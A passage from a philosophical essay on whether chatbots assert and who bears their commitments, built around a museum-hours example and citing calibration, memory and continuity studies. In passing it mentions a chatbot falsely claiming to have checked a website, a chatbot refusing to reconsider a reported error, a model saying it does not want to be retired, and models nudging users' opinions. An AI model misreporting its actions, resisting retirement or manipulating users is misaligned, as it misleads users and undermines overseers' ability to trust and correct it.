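Neither score depends on whether the museum is open. If it is closed on Mondays, the first model's reply is false but still nearly faithful. Yona and colleagues (2026) call such errors "honest mistakes". They propose that "I am confident", from a model, should mean that it would probably give the same answer again. This is a version of the third reading, in which the phrase reports how stable the model's answers are. It gives a clear sense in which a model can misrepresent its position, but the user asked about the museum and takes "certainly" to be about that too. A model trained on an out-of-date timetable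 may repeat the wrong hours every time.

The 2026 paper uses this weaker standard because models' confidence doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones well enough to meet a stronger one. A common measure of this separation, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For realistic factual questions, published values mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that was wrong 25 per cent of the time could reduce its errors to 5 per cent only by withholding 52 per cent of its correct answers.

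Van Elswyk describes a similar dilemma for people. Without hedges, speakers who didn't know something would have to stay silent or pretend to know. Hedging gives them a third option, and Yona and colleagues want models to use it, but it is useful only if models choose their hedges well.

### How well models choose their words

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested five models from the GPT and Gemini families on two sets of factual questions. Unless the researchers told them to, the models didn't hedge at all, even when their repeated answers disagreed. A model that always sounds certain gets an average faithfulness of 0.5 if every level of confidence *c* counts equally:

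∫₀¹ (1 − |1 − *c*|) d*c* = ∫₀¹ *c* d*c* = 0.5

The models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When instructed to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on one set of questions, the best result. Even that score is unimpressive, because a model that added "but it's fifty-fifty" to every answer would score 0.75 by the same arithmetic, and users would learn nothing from its hedges. Decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated even in two of the best cases, which is more informative than the scores.

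Those models are long out of date, and the test may have been unfair, since it scored their words by what human readers take them to mean. If a model consistently used "perhaps" where people would say "almost certainly", someone familiar with its usage could work out what it meant.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for such private vocabularies on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, again measuring confidence by sampling further answers. They then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

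For GPT-5, the average prediction error was 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from other sets. The same hedge therefore went with different levels of confidence depending on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro had errors of only 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges were nearly interchangeable. Within a set of questions, the average confidence levels for its different hedges had a standard deviation of about 8 per cent of their mean, so an observer learned little even from a good prediction.

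Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across tasks, but largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. When they left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A user can probably learn something from whether a model hedges, but not much from which hedge it uses.

Users respond to explanations as well as hedges. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Explanations that reflected the model's own confidence reduced this overestimation. So a chatbot that says "probably" and then gives a long explanation may leave users more confident than the hedge warrants.

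### A penalty for wrong answers

Developers can try to penalize models for misplaced confidence. Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores zero.

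If the model's answer has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is greater than zero if *c*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *c*)*t*, or *c* > *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70 per cent, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points and the model should abstain. If agreement between samples were a good guide to being right, the model that produced "open" nine times out of ten should answer and the one that produced it four times out of ten should not.

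Jülich's certificates also make a system abstain in doubtful cases, but they rely on evidence that outsiders can inspect, whereas this rule relies on the model's own confidence.

The rule as it stands doesn't reward a well-chosen "probably", because it offers only a choice between answering and abstaining. One could add a middle option. Suppose a correct "probably" earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1, while a correct "certainly" earns 2 and a wrong one costs 8. "Certainly" is the better choice if

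2*c* − 8(1 − *c*) > *c* − (1 − *c*)

which means that *c* must be above 0.875. Between 0.5 and 0.875 the model does best with "probably", and below 0.5 it should abstain. Its position would then resemble that of Vullioud's advisers, who gained more from confidence when people listened and lost more when the advice was bad.

Yet it isn't clear that the model itself has anything at stake. When the rule only grades a benchmark, the company gains or loses by the result. When developers use it in training, the penalties change the weights so that the model produces "certainly" less often in doubtful cases. That training is over by the time a user asks about Monday, so the model doesn't lose any points if he finds the doors locked.

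Suppose a tourist office fines a new clerk for every confident mistake in his first month and then stops. He may keep using "certainly" carefully for years out of habit, and visitors can reasonably rely on it. For people, though, penalties for misplaced confidence also provide recourse. A visitor who relied on a wrong "certainly" can complain, and the clerk's reputation will suffer. A scoring rule can make a model's expressions of confidence reliable, but it can't give recourse to someone who relied on a wrong one.

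On a theory like Peirce's, in which the speaker must have something to lose, the rule therefore only shapes the model's wording. It could matter more on Brandom's theory. If training made "certainly" a reliable sign of a well-supported answer, users would have good reason to treat an answer containing it as a stronger claim and to expect stronger reasons for it. But the model would still have to provide those reasons when asked, and the scoring rule does not train it to do that.

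### Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes

Chat products commonly display a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. One might read this notice as hedging every reply, so that "The museum is open on Mondays" means "The museum may be open on Mondays."

Benton and van Elswyk's test suggests that the notice is not a hedge. If it were, a chatbot could follow its answer with "but I don't know that it is" without sounding odd, as it could after "perhaps". However, "The museum is open on Mondays, but I don't know that it is" sounds just as wrong on a page with a notice as on one without. The user can also still ask "How do you know?" Similarly, an author who writes in her preface that the book must contain some errors still asserts each sentence in it.

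Hedging every answer would be of little use because, as Yona and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper, a model that hedges uniformly gives no signal about any particular answer. The notice is the same for two plus two as for something the chatbot could easily get wrong, such as the opening hours of a village museum.

But the notice does give a user who thought the chatbot was infallible a reason to check important answers. If he books a non-refundable trip based on a single reply, he is partly to blame for any loss.

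In this respect, the notice resembles the preface "Don't hold me to this, but…", which van Elswyk distinguishes from a hedge. A speaker who uses it tries to reduce his responsibility for what he says next, but still presents himself as knowing it. Van Elswyk observes that a hearer gains nothing from this reduction, which even gives her a reason to be suspicious.

So the main effect of the notice is to remove part of the user's right to complain. If the museum's published hours were wrong and the chatbot repeated them, the user has been warned about such errors and has little to complain about. If the chatbot replied "Certainly, I've just checked the website" without having run a search, the notice doesn't weaken his complaint, because a general warning about mistakes doesn't excuse a false claim to have checked. And if he reports that the doors were locked and the chatbot refuses to reconsider,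 he can cite the notice in his favour. In Marsili's terms, the notice reduces accountability for ordinary errors but leaves discursive responsibility unchanged.

If a standing disclaimer did remove all accountability, it would make confident replies less useful, because users would know that nobody would be held accountable for a wrong "certainly". A remark in the reply, such as "I found last year's hours but not this year's", is more useful than a standing disclaimer because it concerns the specific claim and lets users know what to check.

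## Who bears the commitment: instance, persona, model or product

Suppose a chatbot tells a user on Saturday that a museum is open on Mondays. On Sunday he asks again in a new session and is told that it is closed on Mondays. If the same speaker gave both answers, it has contradicted itself and is obliged to tell him which claim it gives up. If two speakers gave them, they merely disagree, as two clerks at a tourist office might, and neither has gone back on its claim.

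This can happen even if the chatbot is perfectly consistent within each session. If the network gives "Yes" a probability of *p* and "No" the rest, two separate sessions disagree with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

which is 0.42 when *p* is 0.7. The user will probably complain that "it" told him the opposite yesterday, and it isn't obvious what "it" refers to.

### The argument from memorylessness

A sceptic can argue that nothing is bound on Sunday by what the chatbot said on Saturday:

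1. A speaker is bound tomorrow by today's assertion only if the speaker still exists tomorrow.
2. The speaker must also be able to answer for the assertion then, by defending or withdrawing it.
3. If anything asserts something in a chat session, it is the instance.
4. The instance ends with the session and leaves no memory behind.
5. So nothing is bound tomorrow by what a chatbot asserts today.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) traces the requirement that the speaker still exist to John Locke, who called "person" a forensic term because we can blame someone for a past act, or hold him to a promise, only if he has persisted since. In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026) argue from the lack of memory that a model without added storage "has no commitment" to its earlier exchanges.

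In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr imagines an assistant that gives a user in Amsterdam the starting time of a film in Hong Kong. When the user complains, the assistant promises to be more careful about the time in future. If the promise binds only that instance, and nobody asks that instance about a film again, the instance will never have a chance to keep the promise.

The instance may not end with the session, because chat products usually keep old conversations. The user could reopen Saturday's conversation on Sunday instead of starting a new one, and it would continue with the claim about Monday still in it. The instance is therefore dormant after the session, and ends only when someone deletes the conversation or the company withdraws the model.

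*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports the philosopher Jonathan Birch's view that no interlocutor persists even within a conversation. In his view, only the transcript and the weights connect one run of the network to the next. He calls the apparent conversation partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". If commitment required that kind of persistence, a chatbot's commitment to a claim would lapse before the user could ask it to justify the claim.

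Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections are much richer than a transcript. The network computes intermediate results for every token in a text, and the software stores them for later steps to use. In Llama 3 70B, the step at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. To test whether these stored results matter, they took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as a conscious being. They altered the stored results for the model's own earlier words but left the text unchanged. They then asked the model "who are you?" ten times with each version of the stored results. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original results and a language model every time with the altered ones.

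This is a preliminary result from one model, but it counts against Birch's description of how the steps are connected. It matters less for commitments. In ordinary use, the stored results depend only on the text and the weights, so the software can delete them and recompute them when the user returns. A score, in Brandom's sense, depends on what people have said, which is in the transcript.

### Amnesia, an office and a shift worker

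A woman who signs a loan agreement and later loses her memory still owes the money. The same applies to her assertions. If she signed an affidavit saying that the museum was open last Monday, a lawyer can read it to her, and she can look for evidence or withdraw the statement. So a speaker can be bound by a claim she doesn't remember, provided that someone can put it to her and she can respond. A new instance of a model can respond in the same way if the user pastes in an earlier reply.

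The comparison doesn't help with the requirement that the speaker still exist. The woman in the hospital is clearly the woman who signed, because she has the same body, but a chatbot has nothing similar. Beckmann and Butlin explain that successive parts of a single conversation may run on machines in New York, Texas and California, and that one machine may process many conversations at once.

An office is a better comparison, because its commitments remain when the person holding it leaves. Suppose the museum's director announces in an official letter that it will open on Mondays from June, and then resigns in May. Visitors will hold her successor to the announcement, and he has to open on Mondays or withdraw it, although he didn't make it. Assertions work the same way. If her letter also said that the museum's oldest painting dates from 1510, and he discovers that it is a modern copy, he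 will have to correct what the museum said.

For an office's commitments to pass from one holder to the next, people must be able to tell which statements belong to the office. A remark a director made at a dinner party doesn't bind her successor. There must also be a rule about who speaks for the office next. Chat products have something like both, because the replies appear under the product's name and the company decides which model produces them. But a new instance often has no access to earlier replies, whereas a new director can look up his predecessor's letters.

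Notes can make up for this. When the visitor returns to the tourist office on Sunday and says he heard the museum was open on Mondays, the Sunday clerk finds her colleague's note, "Told visitor open Mon, per museum website." She can now explain why her colleague said so, see that the website has changed, and correct the mistake, even though she didn't make the claim and remembers nothing about it. Without the note, she could still look up the hours, but she couldn't explain her colleague's answer.

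The notes enable the Sunday clerk to answer the visitor, but she owes him an answer because she works for the office that made the claim. A clerk at a rival agency with a copy of the notes could explain the mistake equally well and would owe him nothing. The same distinction applies to an experimental feature, described in Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, for importing memories from other companies' assistants. If a user imports a note that ChatGPT told him the museum was open, Claude can read it, but the import doesn't make the claim Claude's.

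The argument from memorylessness therefore fails if a chatbot speaks for something that outlasts the instance, as a clerk speaks for an office. The comparison doesn't show that a chatbot does this. An office exists because people recognise it and have rules for it, and we still have to find something that plays this role in the chatbot's case.

### What a user is talking to

Philosophers have mostly approached this question by looking for an entity with a mind. David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) that we talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". He calls them quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they have minds.

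According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers gives three reasons for denying that we talk to the model itself. A model is an abstract function that need not run anywhere; unlike its instances, it doesn't change during a conversation; and it behaves too differently across contexts to have one character. He also rejects the hardware, because a conversation moves between machines. A better candidate is a *virtual instance*, which is the model running on one conversation wherever the processing happens.

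However, some products switch models mid-conversation, for example by sending hard questions to a slower model that reasons at length. If each model's part counts as a separate instance, one speaker may claim that the museum is open and another may be asked "How do you know?" Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the single instance even when the model changes, because of the internal connections they describe.

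The thread seems the better choice for commitments. Like the Sunday clerk, the second model has full notes and the same job, and the user would rightly be annoyed if it disowned the first model's answer. But a thread normally lasts only as long as the conversation. If the user starts a new conversation and gets a conflicting answer, Chalmers's view implies that two interlocutors have disagreed.

Stored memory complicates this, since software may carry part of one conversation into the next. Whether the thread continues presumably depends on how much the software carries over. A note that the user likes museums hardly seems enough, but the full text of Saturday's session might be.

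### The persona and the part it plays

The user might instead have been talking to a character. On the role-play view that Shanahan and colleagues set out in 2023, the model plays a part, usually a helpful assistant. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) uses this view to explain why some chatbots talk about their own consciousness. The character extends beyond one conversation, because a user who opens a new session will normally meet the same polite assistant.

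An assistant persona is a better candidate for bearing commitments than a fictional character, because a user can ask it about a contradiction and get a reply. Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes novel and in his leg in the next. Readers noticed, but they couldn't ask Watson to explain, and the mistake was Conan Doyle's. The assistant's reply still comes from an instance that may know nothing of the session containing the conflicting claim.

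Beckmann and Butlin take personas more seriously than the comparison with fiction suggests, because researchers have found traces of them inside models. In one study they describe, Lu and colleagues had small open models play 275 roles and found that internal activity varied mainly with how close the role was to the usual assistant. They then ran a conversation in which a user slowly led a model to talk about its own experience. The model's activity moved steadily away from the assistant's, and when the researchers prevented that movement, the talk of consciousness disappeared.

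Beckmann and Butlin use such results to develop two views of where a mind might be. On the *instance-persona view*, a conversation contains a new mind whenever the persona changes. On the *model-persona view*, the same mind is present whenever a given persona is active in a given model, in any conversation. They don't choose between these and the virtual instance, and each view has an awkward implication about Monday.

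Suppose the user first asks about the museum, then spends an hour drawing the chatbot into talk about its inner life, and finally returns to his plans for Monday. If the change of persona made a new speaker, that speaker could disown the claim about the museum, even though it was made in the same conversation. Beckmann and Butlin mention Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but on the usual view he was the same man and would still have owed any debts from before the accident. In Beckmann and Butlin's experiments, the model didn't maintain the assistant's pattern while it processed the user's words. If the speaker existed only while the pattern was active, nobody would be bound by the claim when the user asked for reasons.

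The model-persona view avoids that problem because the same mind gives Saturday's and Sunday's answers. But this mind has no common record of what it has told people, and it holds an enormous number of conversations at once. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* denies that the traits a persona shows across instances amount to the lasting identity that accountability requires. That seems right about traits, since two clerks from the same training course may be equally polite and well informed without either being bound by what the other said.

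The question also affects what a chatbot should say about itself. Shanahan, in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), considers several things a chatbot's "I" could refer to, including the model, all its running instances, or just one. When the user objects on Sunday that he heard the opposite yesterday, "I never said that" is true if "I" refers to the new instance but false if it refers to the product. The chatbot can avoid this ambiguity by saying "I have no record of that conversation" and then address the claim.

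### Five candidates

Something can bear a commitment without being a mind, as an office does. Whether it can do so depends on whether the user can find it again and what it can then do about the claim.

| Candidate | Can the user find it again? | Can it answer a challenge? | Can it retract for everyone who was told? | Can it bear a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Only by reopening the conversation | Yes, with the full text available | Yes, if its one user comes back | Hardly, since it is confined to one conversation |
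| Persona | Yes, in almost any new session | Yes, but usually without knowing what it said before | No | Its name can lose credibility |
| Trained model | Yes, while someone runs it | Only through an instance | No, its weights keep no list of what it told people | People can retrain or retire it, but it is unclear whether that is a cost to it |
| Product with stored memory | Yes, through the same account | Yes, if it can retrieve the claim | For one user at a time | It can lose users |
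| Company | Yes | It can investigate, but rarely knows why a particular answer came out | In principle, by contacting users | Yes, in money and reputation |

The instance is a good candidate for bearing the commitment during the conversation but a poor one afterward, while the reverse is true of the company. Making the instance easier to find would narrow the gap. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes early proposals for identifiers that would distinguish separate conversations with the same model, mainly so that investigators can trace harm done by AI agents. An identifier would help the museum's visitor only if it led to a record that he or the chatbot could consult.

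### One speaker and many hearers

Everything in the table except the instance has a problem with numbers. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to the museum question 99 times out of 100, which is far steadier than in the earlier example. If 300 people ask, the probability that at least one of them gets a "No" is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

So if the model, the persona or the product is a single speaker, it will nearly always be committed to both the claim that the museum is open and the claim that it is closed. On Brandom's scorekeeping account, it would then be entitled to neither claim, and no user could rely on it.

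Löhr's account of commitments suggests a solution. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to that friend, not to the community at large, to have spoken truly and with good reason. If two clerks at a tourist office give two visitors different hours, the office has to resolve the inconsistency, but each visitor can still hold the office to account for what it told him. Brandom's theory can accommodate this because every participant keeps his own score, so a visitor who heard only "open" records only that claim.

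On this approach, the product can be the speaker without every answer it gives a stranger counting against what it told a particular user. In the museum case, the two answers do clash, because the man received both under the same name and through the same account. He is entitled to treat Sunday's reply as coming from the source that made Saturday's claim, and to ask which one still holds. No single instance contradicted itself, just as neither clerk contradicts herself when the Sunday clerk corrects her colleague.

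Some philosophers would attribute the commitment to the company instead of the office. Löhr quotes Philip Nickel, who thinks it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for an assertion, and Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who treat a system's outputs as speech acts made on behalf of the engineers who designed it. Löhr accepts this for transactions, such as ordering chocolate through Amazon's Alexa, where the customer is dealing with Amazon. But if an imaginary later Alexa that adapts to its owner wrongly says that the sun is shining, he thinks it makes no sense to resent Amazon, unless the device is bad enough to be defective. He concludes that either such machines don't really speak or we should broaden our notion of responsibility to cover them, and he prefers the second option.

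Löhr's argument depends heavily on the imaginary device, whose early mistakes Amazon can excuse because it is still learning. Current chatbots don't change their weights in conversation, so that excuse isn't available. A tourist office must also answer for what its clerks say, even though it doesn't control each sentence. Löhr has a stronger point about reasons. When the device fails to make a purchase it has promised, Amazon can check whether the program works but can't say why the device failed. Likewise, a court might make a chatbot's developer pay for a costly mistake, but a user who wants reasons to believe the museum is open on Mondays will get a better answer from the chatbot than from the developer.

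The company may therefore stand behind the product without being the one that answers challenges, as a city stands behind its tourist office. But a tourist office needs a record of what it told people to answer challenges well, so how well the product can do this depends largely on what it stores.

### What chatbots remember between sessions

In autumn 2026 the main chat products can all carry information from one session to another.

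While the user chats, Claude saves memories by topic, such as the user's job, their projects, the people and places in their life, and how they like Claude to communicate. The user can read, change or delete each topic, or tell Claude to do so. By default, Anthropic leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion. On paid plans, Claude can also search past conversations on request and link to the original chats. Claude neither saves memories from incognito chats nor includes those chats in later searches.

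According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps. Depending on the account, the user may see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, which they can correct, or a list of saved items, which they can delete. A list of sources may appear under a personalised reply, though it may not show everything that influenced it. OpenAI also warns that memory doesn't keep every detail. OpenAI measured factual recall at 82.8 per cent in 2026, up from 67.9 per cent in 2025, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

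Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says users can give Gemini information to remember by typing it in or by mentioning it during a conversation. Gemini can also use past chats and connected apps to personalise its replies, and Google is introducing a switch that turns this off for a single chat.

These features are built around the user. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the user's name, favourite colour and dietary preferences as examples, and everything on Anthropic's list concerns the user or their work. None of the three companies describes a list of claims that the chatbot has made and still stands by. The programmer Simon Willison observed in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of past chats left out the chatbot's replies. He was understandably relieved, because this made a bad answer less likely to spoil later conversations. OpenAI has rebuilt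 the feature since then, so his observation may no longer hold.

Leaving the replies out also causes a problem. Suppose the software notes on Saturday that the user "plans to visit the museum on Monday". On Sunday a new instance may find this note, assume the plan was the user's own idea, and warn him that the museum is closed on Mondays. The warning is correct, but the note records only a fact about the user and omits that the plan came from the chatbot's mistake.

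Searching old conversations is more promising, because it can bring back the chatbot's own words. If the user asks Claude what they discussed about the museum, the search may find the Saturday session, and the new instance can defend or correct what it finds there. But the user normally has to ask, and he may not know he has reason to, since a person who got a wrong answer usually thinks it was right.

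It also matters who controls the record. Speakers in Hamblin's dialogues control their own commitment stores, but in chat products the hearer is the user, who can edit the memory and so could add a claim the chatbot never made or delete one it did make. Letting users edit makes sense for facts about themselves, which they know best, but it makes the memory weak evidence of the chatbot's commitments. The original conversation is much better evidence.

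### Tests of continuity

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) asks whether a chatbot remains the same interlocutor from one session to the next. Natangelo's five requirements are that the chatbot remember important facts and bring them up when they matter, keep its goals, notice and correct its own errors, keep a stable voice and stable positions, and stay in its role. For example, if a user mentions a food allergy in the first session and asks for help with meals in the fifth, a continuous interlocutor would take the allergy into account without a reminder.

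Natangelo thinks current systems can't meet these requirements at any size, because what companies call memory is retrieval of stored notes rather than retention in the model itself. That may be a good reason to deny that a chatbot has a continuous self, but it isn't a reason to deny that commitments last. The Sunday clerk also retrieves her colleague's note, and the visitor still gets the correction he is owed.

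Natangelo's test also demands some things that commitment doesn't. A clerk who is cheerful on Saturday and curt on Sunday hasn't broken any commitment. His requirement about corrections is more relevant. If a user corrects the chatbot, it must behave differently from then on and record the change "as a new operative commitment". A new session can lose a retraction as easily as a claim. If the user persuaded the chatbot on Saturday that the museum is closed, Sunday's instance may say it is open, and the user has to correct it again.

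*The Narrative Continuity Test* is a framework and contains no measurements. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, built a benchmark from 2,400 simulated histories, each with 10 to 50 sessions at least a day apart. In these histories a user's opinions on health, politics, values or products stay the same, change because of new evidence, or come into conflict. Human annotators rated his stance after each session between −1 and 1, and the benchmark compares the chatbot's estimate with theirs. After a change based on evidence, the score is roughly

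1 − (distance from the estimate to the new stance) / (distance from the old stance to the new one)

If a user's view of a treatment falls from 0.6 to −0.2 after he reads a study, and the chatbot estimates his new view at 0.4, the score is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. If the chatbot's estimate stays at 0.6, the score is zero.

Myakala and colleagues tested seven models and found a trade-off. The models that adapted most to the user did badly at resisting drift, by which they mean a change in the user's opinion caused by the model's nudging rather than by evidence, while those that kept closer to the facts missed real changes of mind. The models include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations old. A program generated 60 per cent of the histories.

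The bigger limitation here is that *BeliefShift* tracks the user's beliefs and not the chatbot's claims. A chatbot could score perfectly while telling the user one day that the museum is open and the next day that it is closed. Myakala and colleagues do observe that retrieving a user's old statement doesn't reveal whether he has since taken it back. The same applies to the chatbot's own statements, so memory can bring back a claim that the chatbot has retracted, just as an outdated list of claims can.

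### When the company replaces the model

A company can replace the model that produces a product's replies while keeping the product's name, accounts and stored memories. *LAAF* (2026) warns that, because of such an update, a system that passes inspection one day may behave dangerously the next. In the museum example, an update on Saturday night could explain why Sunday's answer differs, and the visitor may never learn that it happened.

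If the model bore the commitments, they would end when the company retired it, or nobody would be left to honour them. Either way, claims would be too easy to escape. A tourist office can't disown last week's answers by replacing its staff. If the product bears the commitments, the new model takes them over, as the new museum director did, and has to defend or withdraw what its predecessor said.

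A new model can vouch for some of an old model's claims better than others. When a user reopens a conversation after the model has been replaced, the new model receives the old model's replies as part of the text. If one of them contains a calculation, the new model can work through it and either confirm it or find the mistake. If the old reply was "I checked the website this morning", the new model needs a record of the search to vouch for it, or has to check again.

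An update can also correct an error without retracting it. A model trained on newer data may give the right hours to everyone who asks, but the people who received the wrong hours are not told about the mistake. A newspaper that gets a fact wrong prints a correction naming the mistake, because readers of the first article may not read the next one on the subject. A chatbot's developer could search stored conversations for the false claim and notify the users, but this would be expensive, and many users would object to the search.

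Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the developer doesn't know whom to notify. It can release a corrected version, but the old copies will keep giving the old hours for as long as people run them.

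## Whether something that cannot be blamed can be held to its word

If a clerk at a tourist office keeps sending visitors to a locked museum, people stop believing him and his manager talks to him about it. A chatbot that makes the same mistake may lose its company some customers, but it is hard to say what the chatbot itself loses. Several philosophers think, for quite different reasons, that this disqualifies it from making assertions.

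### Sanctions and a thermometer

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, require two things of an asserter. Its outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. They accept that further training may give a model the descriptive function, so their case against chatbots rests on sanctions:

1. Assertion is a social practice with norms, and a speaker can take part only if others can sanction it for breaking them.
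2. Others can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it.
3. Losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot.
4. So chatbots can't assert anything.

Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right. Butlin and Viebahn also accept that some models are sensitive to this, because developers adjust the weights in response to people's ratings. But in a passage that Löhr quotes, about Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, they hold that such systems have no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for them. Those two systems are several years old, but the argument is about interests rather than ability, so greater capability alone doesn't exempt a newer model.

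To show why sensitivity isn't enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, yet it seems implausible that it asserts anything or that pressing the button penalises it. They conclude that the thermometer lacks interests.

According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn give no full account of interests, but suggest that to have them a system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about some property of itself or its environment. As in Piwek's argument, it is unclear whether caring has to be a feeling. If it doesn't, even a thermometer may care about its accuracy. On a reading in between, caring might require the system to give something up to protect its credibility, as a shopkeeper refunds a customer to keep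 his good name. Experimenters could test whether a system does this.

Williams and Bayne take the mixed result as support for their view that chatbots proto-assert, as toddlers do, since losing credibility isn't bad for a toddler in any robust sense either. But a thermometer also meets two of the three conditions, so the same reasoning might imply that it proto-asserts too. They answer that a thermometer can't defend or explain a reading, doesn't switch between reporting and other uses of language, and has nothing like beliefs. If it had these features, they say, the intuition that it doesn't even proto-assert would weaken.

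Suppose that, when someone presses the button, the thermometer replies, "I was in direct sun until noon, so take off four degrees." It still has nothing to lose, but it is much harder to dismiss as an instrument. Perhaps the original thermometer failed to assert anything because it couldn't answer a complaint, rather than because it had no stake in the outcome. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that the talking version only seems to assert, because the things we know that explain themselves are people, who have interests. The example doesn't settle which explanation is right.

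### Whether retraining is a penalty

Developers and users already do things to chatbots that resemble sanctions. Such a measure counts as a sanction on the speaker only if it is applied to whatever made the false claim and is bad for it.

Retraining affects the model, or its next version, but does not change the conversation in which the user heard about Monday. It also looks more like a lesson than a penalty. If the tourist office sends a careless clerk on a course about opening hours, he may resent losing his Saturday, but knowing the hours does him no harm. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) make the same distinction between rehabilitation and punishment, and they link punishment to suffering.

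The money a company loses when users leave makes no difference to the model unless the company responds by retraining or replacing it.

Withdrawing a model from service is the closest thing to dismissing it. A clerk who loses his job loses his wages and perhaps work that he enjoyed. If a model has no wages, needs or preferences, the company takes nothing from it by switching it off. Even if a model outputs that it doesn't want to be retired, those words alone are weak evidence that retirement is bad for it, because its training text contains many stories about machines that fear this.

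These measures change a chatbot without clearly hurting it. Whether that matters depends on what sanctions are for. If hearers need sanctions to keep speakers accurate, retraining can work just as well, and in one respect better, since a clerk who faces sanctions may still decide that a lie is worth the risk. But if a speaker who misleads someone ought to suffer for it, retraining is no substitute. The third condition makes sense only if sanctions are meant to make speakers suffer, because the self-calibrating thermometer already meets the need for accuracy.

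### A liar, a dying witness and an anonymous author

Even among people, those who assert something don't always risk a penalty.

Butlin and Viebahn require that losing credibility be bad for the speaker, not that he feel bad about it. A shameless liar who doesn't mind being disbelieved is therefore not a counterexample, since he is usually still worse off when nobody will lend him money or answer his calls for help. But a liar who is a hermit and wants to be left alone could be better off whenever people stop consulting him. If he tells a hiker that there is no path over the hill, he is still lying, and he does it by asserting something false.

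A dying witness names a man as the person who stabbed her. If she is lying and the truth comes out a week later, after she has died, nobody can do anything to her. Yet she has plainly asserted that he did it, and courts in common-law countries have long admitted such statements as evidence. Her reputation could still suffer, but it would be strange if we had to settle the disputed ethical question of whether that is bad for her in order to know whether she accused anyone.

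An anonymous author who publishes one leaflet and never writes again is a problem for the first condition, because readers cannot keep track of his credibility. Marsili would still count the author as accountable, just as he counts the prank caller in the phone box.

Butlin and Viebahn can count all three people as asserters, since they require only that an asserter be *capable* of being sanctioned. People could penalise the witness if she recovered, the author if someone unmasked him, and the hermit by some means other than ignoring him. Only their circumstances would have to change. It seems fair to treat a chatbot differently, because making it sanctionable would mean giving it interests, which would change what kind of thing it is.

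However, it doesn't explain the duties of these speakers. The witness faces no penalty, and the police at her bedside know it. They can still ask whether there was enough light to see the man's face, and she owes them an answer or an admission that she isn't sure. The threat of a sanction can't be what binds her then. Perhaps only a being with interests can be bound in this way, but the thermometer example doesn't show that, because a thermometer couldn't have answered the question anyway.

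### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady don't rely on loss of credibility. Their argument combines Brandom's theory with a widespread view about machines:

1. To assert something is to perform an act for which the speaker is responsible to others.
2. Machines can't be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines can't assert or testify to anything.
4. So a machine's output can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for it.

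Sparrow and Flenady report that the second premise is close to a consensus in the ethics of AI. Their own reason for it comes from Wittgenstein. To hold someone morally responsible, we must be able to conceive of their feeling remorse and of our punishing them. We distinguish remorse from mere irritation at the consequences by looking at a person's face and listening to their voice. If something that looked like a filing cabinet claimed to feel remorse, we would have no basis for making that distinction. They admit that this argument is controversial and say that readers may accept the premise for other reasons.

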